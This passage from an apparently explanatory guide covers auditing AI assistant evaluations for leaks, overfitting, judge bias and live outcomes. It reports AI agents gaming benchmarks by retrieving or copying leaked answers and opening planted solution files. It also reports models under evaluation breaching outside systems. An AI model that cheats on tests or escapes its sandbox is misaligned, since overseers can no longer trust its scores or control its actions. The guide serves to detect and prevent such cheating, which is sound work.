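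The prompt should state the same rule. CAISI once told models not to look up any additional details about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new rule allows the source code and forbids published analyses of the flaw. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites findings that naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduces this behaviour, whereas cutting off the network doesn't end it. But an instruction doesn't prove that the model complied, and Angulo and colleagues don't accept one as a control.

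### Indexes, memory, caches and logs

Test answers can leak to a product even if it has no web access. The shop should check four places for leaks before it trusts a score.

The assistant is most likely to find the answers in the retrieval index, the collection of documents it searches. Someone saves the eval questions and approved answers in a shared folder, and a program that adds new documents to the index every night picks up the file. The assistant then retrieves the approved answer word for word. To check for this, the shop can put a canary string in every eval file and search the index for it. A colleague may have pasted the answers elsewhere without the canary, so the shop should also send each eval question to the search tool and look for near-copies of the approved answer in the results. A help page that customers can read should stay in the index, even if it answers an eval question.

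Memory can carry information from one run to the next. Suppose the assistant keeps notes about each customer, and in the first run a simulated customer corrects it: "No, I only need a new lid." In the next run, the assistant offers a lid immediately. The shop should start every attempt with an empty memory, then run the eval set twice to check that nothing carries over. If the score on 200 cases rises from 80% to 86%, with 14 failures becoming passes and two passes becoming failures, something has probably carried over. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 0.4% of the time.

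A response cache stores finished answers and returns them when the same or a similar question comes up again. If the new version of the assistant receives the old version's stored answers, the test compares the old version with itself and finds no difference. A cache also makes an unreliable assistant look consistent. If the second and third runs return the first answer, an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time will appear to succeed three times in a row just as often, instead of 42% of the time. The shop should turn the response cache off for tests and confirm in the logs that no answer came from it. (Many providers also cache the processed prompt to save money. That is harmless, because the model still writes a new answer.)

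Logs of past runs reveal the most, since they can contain the questions, earlier answers and the judge's comments together. The shop should store them where the assistant's account has no permission to read, then check by logging in with that account and trying to open them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solution and test files in the agent's environment and records whether the agent opens them. Every recorded access is real, but an agent can cheat in other ways, so the count is a minimum for how often it cheats. The shop could set a similar trap by putting one of its invented voucher codes in a file called "approved answers" and looking for any attempt that opens the file or repeats the code.

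### Reviewing transcripts

A transcript records everything an agent did during an attempt, including its searches, the files it opened and the results it received. Reading transcripts is the main way to learn whether the agent worked out an answer or found it, because the final answer may look the same either way.

Few teams have time to read them all, so CAISI has language models do most of the work. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the steps:

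1. Write a list of known ways to cheat on the test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and add a category for anything else.
2. Give three reviewer models this list, the full transcript, the score and the intended solution.
3. Have each reviewer name the suspicious messages and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. Average the ratings. CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5, and people confirmed each instance of successful cheating.

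Giving reviewers the intended solution matters a lot, because without it they flagged legitimate but unusual approaches, especially in hacking exercises. CAISI also advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but won't see cases the reviewers missed. Because its reviewers struggled to infer from the transcript whether the agent had passed, CAISI tells them. Cursor withheld the result from its auditor, so a pass on a hard task couldn't make an innocent search look suspicious. The shop could also withhold the results for a first review and add them afterwards.

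Reviewers still miss things, as Anthropic's original program did. People also disagree about how to classify passing attempts. Two members of Luo's team labelled 39 of them as legitimate, undeserved or deliberately exploited, and agreed on 31. The automatic review matched their labels on all 31, but those were the clearer cases.

For this reason, the shop should also have a person read some passing transcripts that the reviewers did not flag. If the person reads 60 of these, chosen at random, and finds no leak, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged passes contain a leak that a person would recognise.

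### Blocking sites and cleaning the environment

The simplest way to stop web leaks is to block the sites that carry the answers. Anthropic did this for Humanity's Last Exam, applying one blocklist to both the search tool and the page-fetching tool. It then had a model review every transcript, because a blocklist covers only known sites. Protections added by a test's creators don't solve this either. Han and colleagues found that people had re-uploaded restricted benchmarks to open pages, sometimes after removing the canary string.

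An allowlist, which blocks everything except approved sites, is safer but can remove legitimate help. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run fully offline, while models in security tests may install software packages and use a few approved sites. A web research test can't simply go offline, but it can use a fixed collection of pages. Chen et al. (2026) built such a version of BrowseComp, with documents that people had checked. The shop could likewise test its assistant on a saved copy of its help centre, which would also ensure that every version of the assistant searches the same pages.

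Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* setup has no network access, and it removes all project history after the original bug report. But deleting the obvious copy of a fix often leaves others. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the model copied code from compiled versions, installed copies and duplicate source folders, so these had to be removed as well as the history. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that one benchmark had removed other branches of the code, but its version tags could still lead to the solution.

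Luo and colleagues test a repair in two ways. They repeat the recorded shortcut to confirm that it no longer works, then let agents attempt the task from scratch and review any new passes. In one case, the repair closed the original shortcut, but agents could still get the same information another way. A repair must also let legitimate solutions pass, or it has made the task impossible.

The grader should run separately from the agent. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, the agent can contact only the model it runs on. The harness then copies the agent's code changes into a clean environment and grades them there, so nothing else the agent altered can affect the result. Isolation can still fail, as it did in July 2026, when models under evaluation breached outside systems. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary separately, since the transcript of a system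 that has crossed it may be unreliable.

### Rescoring without the affected cases

A team that finds leaked answers can count them as wrong. This is quick, but it usually lowers the score too much, because the system might have been able to work out an answer it looked up. Removing the leak and running the cases again is fairer. Anthropic did this for its multi-agent BrowseComp scores, including those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to that model's system card. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for an unnamed leading model that had copied fixes from GitHub.

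| Model and test | Passes affected | Still correct without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 11 | 5 (45%) |
| Unnamed model, SWE-bench Pro | 351 | 237 (68%) |

The Cursor audit fits this pattern. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score, but closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14 points. The number of leaked answers is therefore a poor estimate of how much a leak inflated the score.

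Rerunning only the affected passes makes the new score slightly too low. An assistant that handles a ticket correctly 75% of the time will fail one rerun in four even if no leak helped it the first time, and the tickets it failed the first time are not rerun. If the shop can afford it, it should run the whole eval set again in the clean environment. Chance should then turn about as many failures into passes as passes into failures. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of SWE-bench Pro in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were blocked and only 15 of its failures became passes, so chance can explain only a small part of the drop.

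Sometimes the shop can't close a leak, for example because a customer has posted the question and its answer on a site that the assistant needs. The shop should then drop that ticket for every version it is comparing, including those that never found the page, so that all the scores cover the same tickets.

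## Checking a support assistant's evaluation step by step

Suppose the shop has a new version of its assistant ready for release in December 2026. The engineer has told it to end every reply with a concrete next step and then close the conversation. She has also added a dozen narrower rules after reading tickets the old version failed. The release and its figures are invented, but a team could run all of these checks today.

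The team first writes down the test's purpose, which is to decide whether the new version solves more customers' problems than the old one. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. Its intended readers include companies that deploy AI systems. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to record how they will use the result and whether the test measures their aim directly or only by proxy. The shop's offline test is a proxy, because a judge can grade a reply but can't see whether the kettle works afterwards. The team therefore plans a live test as well and sets the pass rules for both before seeing any scores.

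### Building the three sets

The team exports 1,200 tickets from the past six months. For each ticket, it records the source, the date, the customer, the product, the returns policy then in force, who wrote the reference answer and who has read the ticket. If some tickets leak, the team can use this record to remove only those. For example, if the team learns that a colleague fine-tuned a model on the August export, it can drop the August tickets and keep the rest.

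Next, a program replaces names and order numbers with placeholders and looks for tickets with similar wording or meaning. A person checks the borderline pairs, and the team removes 160 duplicates. The team has to do this before dividing the tickets, or near-copies will end up on both sides of the split. But removing duplicates changes the mix of tickets. If forty customers wrote about the same broken-down van, only one of those tickets remains, although late deliveries are a large part of the real workload. So the team records how many original tickets each remaining one represents and can weight the score accordingly.

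Two support workers then separately grade sample replies to each ticket. Anthropic recommends keeping only cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and writing a reference solution that passes every grader. Another 140 tickets fail this check, which leaves 900. Faulty cases can greatly distort a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and 95% after people had fixed the test and given the model a less restrictive harness. One of the original graders had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and an engineer who tuned a prompt on cases like that would be fitting it to the grader's mistakes.

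The set also needs customers who should not get a refund, or a version that refunds everyone will score best. Anthropic had this problem with web search in Claude, and wrote some questions that required a search and others that the model should answer without one.

The team links any two tickets that share a customer or an incident, and keeps each chain of linked tickets in a single set. Splitting by customer alone can put complaints about one faulty kettle in different sets, and splitting by topic alone can separate one customer's tickets in a long dispute about several products. Incidents must be defined narrowly, because a topic as broad as "refunds" would link nearly every ticket into one chain. The team then balances the broad categories across the sets, as Trivedy recommends, which leaves 300 cases each for development, selection and the sealed set.

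*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an international standard for this step. It recommends using a handful of cases for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It calls tuning on the final cases one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The Network wrote this for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks, and its percentages are only a rule of thumb. The number of cases matters more. A fifth of 5,000 tickets makes a good sealed set, but a fifth of 50 is only ten tickets, so each one changes the score by 10 percentage points.

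### Access rights and the limit on sealed scoring

Engineers can read the development cases but see only total scores from the selection set. A support manager who doesn't work on the prompt keeps the sealed set, and a program scores the assistant on it and reports "pass" or "fail" to the engineers. The engineers' coding agents usually have the same permissions as the engineers, so the team has to lock them out of the restricted files too. The assistant's account can't open any eval file, and the team checks the assistant's search index and memory for leftover eval material before each run.

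The Network also advises tagging every log with the purpose of the run, such as debugging, development or final test. These tags help the shop keep test runs out of its fine-tuning data. The log should also record the model version, provider and settings, because a provider can change the score by changing how it serves the model.

Even a well-guarded sealed set becomes less reliable with use, because the team learns something from each result. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use. Using a new set for every version would be cleaner, but it takes a huge amount of data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that measuring ten models to within one point with 99% confidence would take 380,000 examples.

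The shop can work out what reuse costs in its own case. If the engineers hear only "pass" or "fail", there are two possible histories after one scoring, four after two, and so on. Over $T$ scorings, the answers could have led them to at most $N = 2^T - 1$ different versions. A margin of error that holds for all of these at once, with 95% confidence, is

$$\text{margin} = z_N \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

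where $p$ is the score, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z_N$ is the point on the normal curve with a probability of $0.025/N$ beyond it. For a score of 84% on 300 cases, the margin is 4.1 points with one scoring, 6.2 with four and 8.6 with ten. These are worst cases, since a real engineer doesn't exploit every answer. The shop settles on four scorings, after which the sealed set becomes a development set and the manager brings in a new one.

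A counter in the scoring program can enforce the limit. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes software that emails developers when they have used a test set too often. The software also estimates how many examples they need. Its creators added this feature after seeing that even experienced engineers at large technology companies had no idea how many they needed.

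### An 11-point gain or a 5-point gain

Each version answers every case once, with these results:

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 80% | 91% | 11 points |
| Sealed set | 79% | 84% | 5 points |
| Gap between the sets | 1 point | 7 points | 6 points |

The new version's 7-point gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{300} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{300}} = 0.027$$

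or 2.7 points. If the sets were equally hard and nobody had tuned on either, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. So the development score is probably too high, which is unsurprising given that the engineer wrote a dozen rules while reading those tickets.

The new version beats the old one on both sets, so the gap doesn't show that it is worse. The gap doesn't prove overfitting either, because the development tickets may be easier. The old version's 1-point gap suggests that they aren't much easier, but that gap has a standard error of 3.3 points.

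Comparing the gains removes most of this uncertainty, because both versions answered the same tickets. Suppose the new version fixes 39 development cases and breaks 6, and fixes 27 sealed cases and breaks 12. Each gain has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gains differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 3.0 points. A difference of two standard errors is decent evidence of overfitting, but weaker than the 7-point gap alone suggested.

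The sealed gain matters most for the release decision. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the new version probably does better by the judge's standard. This interval assumes that all 300 tickets are independent. If the linked tickets came in pairs with results correlated at 0.3, the standard error would be 14% larger and the interval would nearly reach zero. Larger teams can model such effects directly. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

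The new version scores 85% on the selection set, only one point above its sealed score. If the team had picked a version that scored well by chance, its selection score would be too high as well, so the more likely cause of the gap is rules that fit particular development tickets. The next test is to delete the dozen rules and run the development and selection sets again. If the development score drops to 86% and the selection score stays at 85%, the rules didn't help other customers.

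This test should not use the sealed set. Deleting the rules also creates a new version that nobody has scored on sealed cases, so the team would have to use another of its four scorings on it. The version it tested passed, so the team decides to continue with that version and clean up the prompt for the next release. It reports a gain of 5 points and includes that figure whenever it mentions the 11.

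A good score on the sealed set can still mislead if both sets share the same weakness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a well-known test in which an agent does household tasks in a text-based world. Automatically improved harnesses scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including task types left out of the tuning set. The study attributes this to the strong model that wrote the harnesses, which may have built prior knowledge of the benchmark into them. The shop runs a similar but smaller risk if it asks a language model to write both its prompt and its test tickets.

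Extra compute can also raise both scores. If the new version drafts three replies and sends the best one, the improvement may be real, but the old version might have improved as much with three drafts. The shop should compare the two versions with the same number of model calls per ticket, or at least report what each costs to run.

How well tuning carries over to new cases varies a lot. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tuned harnesses on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench, chose among them on 10 and tested them on the remaining 34. The test score rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The study concludes that the tuning overfitted severely, but each test task is worth almost 3 points, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of a few points.

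*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) adds new tasks after the first round of tuning and checks whether the earlier improvement helps with them. With GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, the improvement helped little or did harm. This test suits a product with a steady supply of new tickets, and the shop can run it by scoring the last few released versions on each new sealed set the manager brings in.

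### Checking the judge against people

The judge produced all of these scores, so the team has to check whether it grades both versions by the same standard. Both versions answer 200 new tickets, and support staff grade the 400 replies without knowing which version wrote each one or what the judge decided. The tickets must be new because the team wrote the judge's instructions while looking at older human labels, and a judge can overfit to labels just as a prompt can overfit to tickets.

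| | Judge | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 79% | 78% |
| New version passes | 84% | 81% |
| Gain | 5 points | 3 points |

A judge that overrates replies distorts the comparison mainly when it overrates one version more than the other. Here it overrates the old version by 1 point and the new one by 3. If the judge and the staff disagree on 18 of the old version's replies and 22 of the new one's, this 2-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it is no reason for alarm.

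The check is fairly weak, though. With 200 tickets, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in bias only if the difference is at least about 9 points. The staff's own verdicts are also uncertain. If they rate the new version better on 18 tickets and worse on 12, the interval for their 3-point gain runs from about −2 to 8 points.

The team had agreed to treat a difference of two standard errors, or about 6 points, as an alarm. The likely causes would be a style that the judge scores too highly, a criterion that rewards the wrong thing, or a silent update to the judge model. As a next test, the team would read the replies where the judge's grades differ from the staff's labels, remove whatever those replies have in common, such as a closing summary, and have the judge grade them again. Meanwhile, the team would base its decisions on the staff's labels alone. If it then changed the judge,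 it would also have to rescore the old version of the assistant, since scores from two judges aren't comparable.

The Network asks evaluators to validate model judges against human judgments on a representative sample. Anthropic agrees and suggests two easy additions, letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information and using a separate judge for each criterion.

### The live test

After the offline checks pass, the shop randomly assigns 10,000 conversations to the two versions over two weeks, keeping each customer on one version. It then waits another week to see which customers come back with the same problem by chat, email or phone.

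| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Closed without staff | 3,000 (60%) | 3,300 (66%) |
| Of those, returned with the same problem | 300 (10%) | 660 (20%) |
| Lasting resolutions | 2,700 (54.0%) | 2,640 (52.8%) |

A team that watched only the first percentage would celebrate, because closures rose by 6 points, with a standard error of about 1. But twice the share of those customers came back. To get lasting resolutions, the team multiplies the share of closed conversations by the share of those customers who didn't return:

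$$0.60 \times 0.90 = 54.0\% \qquad 0.66 \times 0.80 = 52.8\%$$

The 1.2-point fall could be due to chance. Its standard error is 1.0 point, and the shop would need about 27,000 conversations on each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. The rise in returns is too large to be explained by chance, and about 200 closed conversations on each version would usually have been enough to reveal it. The team chose the return rate as its guardrail because such a small sample can reveal a rise like this. It would ship only if it could rule out a rise of more than 2 points, and the interval here runs from about 8 to 12 points.

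The shop needs to consider the return rate together with lasting resolutions, because the return rate can also rise when an assistant takes on harder conversations. A version that closed 70% of conversations with a return rate of 15% would produce lasting resolutions in 59.5% of conversations, and the shop might reasonably want it despite the alarm. With 66% of conversations closed, the new version would need a return rate no higher than about 18% to match the old one.

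Harder conversations could explain most of the extra returns. The new version closed 300 more conversations than the old one, and there were 360 more returns. If the old version would have passed those 300 conversations to staff, and almost none of those customers got what they needed, they would account for about 300 of the extra returns. The likely cause is the instruction to close after giving a next step. Another possibility is that the next steps sound convincing but don't work, which would also affect customers the old version would have helped. A faulty batch of kettles is unlikely to be the cause, since random assignment would have sent those customers to both versions.

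To find out, someone reads 100 of the returned conversations and counts how many customers had asked for a person or had a problem only staff could fix. The engineer then removes the closing instruction, keeps the next steps and runs a new test. The shop takes the new version offline without waiting for the answer, because there is no gain to offset the extra returns. If every returning customer ends up with a staff member, the new version also gives staff slightly more cases than the old one (2,360 compared with 2,300).

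None of the offline checks could have caught this, because each test case ended with the assistant's reply. The team can now add some of the returned tickets to the development set as test cases in which the customer writes again two days later. A March report from NIST (2026) lists unexpected consequences among the reasons to keep measuring AI systems after release, but says the methods and best practices for doing so are still at an early stage.

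### The record behind a score

The head of support has to approve the next attempt, and she could not judge it well from a single number. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and wants companies to apply it to their internal benchmarks too. The trail should report what reviewers found and removed, any unstated requirements built into the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the test.

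For the shop, this fits on a page. The team would report that it discarded 300 of 1,200 tickets and why, that the new version scored 91% on cases the engineer had read and 84% on cases she hadn't, that this was the first of four sealed scorings, and that the gain was 2 points larger by the judge's scores than by the staff's. If some sealed tickets are more recent than the model's training data, their score belongs there too. The failed live test also belongs there, because the next version's success will be less impressive to readers who know it was the second attempt.

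Ganhotra's article is an argument and offers no evidence that audit trails lead to better decisions, but its examples show how little buyers often learn about an evaluation. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without revealing what was in the benchmark. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI didn't publish which tasks were broken.

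The shop should ask the same of any vendor selling it a support assistant. A vendor's "70% resolution rate" means little until the vendor explains which conversations it counts and how many customers came back. Better still, the shop can run the vendor's assistant on tickets of its own. If the vendor wants to see what the test is like, the shop can share a representative sample and keep the rest hidden, as NIST suggests for evaluators who can't publish everything.

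### Costs, and where a small team should start

The costs below are rough estimates for this invented shop, leaving out model charges, which vary widely.

| Control | Cost | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | 10 hours once, if a program fills in most fields | A case of unknown origin |
| Duplicate removal and linked split | 2 days once | Near-copies in two sets |
| Two reviewers for each case | 100 hours once | The reviewers disagree |
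| Access rights and use counter | Half a day once | A fifth scoring, or access by any other account |
| Sealed scoring | 1 hour per release | Gains on the two sets differ by two standard errors |
| Judge check | 15 hours per release | Judge's and staff's gains differ by two standard errors |
| Live guardrail | 2 days once, then a three-week wait per release | The team can't rule out a 2-point rise in returns |
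| Release record | 1 hour per release | A missing entry |

Few small teams have the resources to do all of this, and the official guidance doesn't help them choose. The Network calls it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should put first, so any order is a matter of judgement.

The return rate is a good place to start. Most ticket systems already record who wrote and when, so a basic version takes a day or two to build. It was also the only check in this example that would have stopped the release. A shop with 300 conversations a week won't detect small changes in the rate, but it would notice a doubling within a few weeks.

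Locking away some new tickets before anyone on the team reads them is almost as urgent, because nobody can do it afterwards, and it takes only an hour. The team can put off grading the tickets until a decision depends on them, and can leave the duplicates and the reference answers until then too.

After that, the team can build a small development set. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 cases, which it considers enough at this stage because early changes tend to have large effects. A set that size can show that a change fixed half the failures, but it can't show which of two similar versions is better. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out cases.

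In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) suggest starting even smaller, by picking one recent mistake and writing a check for it. The shop could start with false promises about refunds, which code can detect by comparing the reply with the payment records. Because single runs are noisy, Mullen and Gunderman would track pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking a change after one failure. The shop may still prefer to block a change after a single false refund promise, then investigate.

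Anthropic and the Google engineers disagree about when to start writing evals. Anthropic says that writing them early forces a team to decide what success means, while Mullen and Gunderman would rely on instinct and daily use until a coding agent can help develop itself. The engineers' advice makes sense for a prototype that only its developers use. The shop already has customers, so it has no reason to wait.

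All of these companies sell AI models or tools, and their advice rests mostly on their own experience. Trivedy, for example, describes the results of LangChain's method mostly in words, saying that evals became "much more reliable", and LangChain sells the logging software that the method relies on. The shop can still follow the advice to hold cases back, because independent experiments with prompt optimisers support it. It should be more cautious about the claim that an automatic loop will improve its assistant, which it can test by running one on the development set and scoring the result on the locked tickets.

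Once the team relies on a judge for decisions, the next step is to check that judge. Labelling fifty replies from each version takes about three hours and will show whether the judge is badly wrong. A separate selection set, linked splits and a second reviewer for every case can wait until the team is comparing many versions whose scores differ by only a few points.
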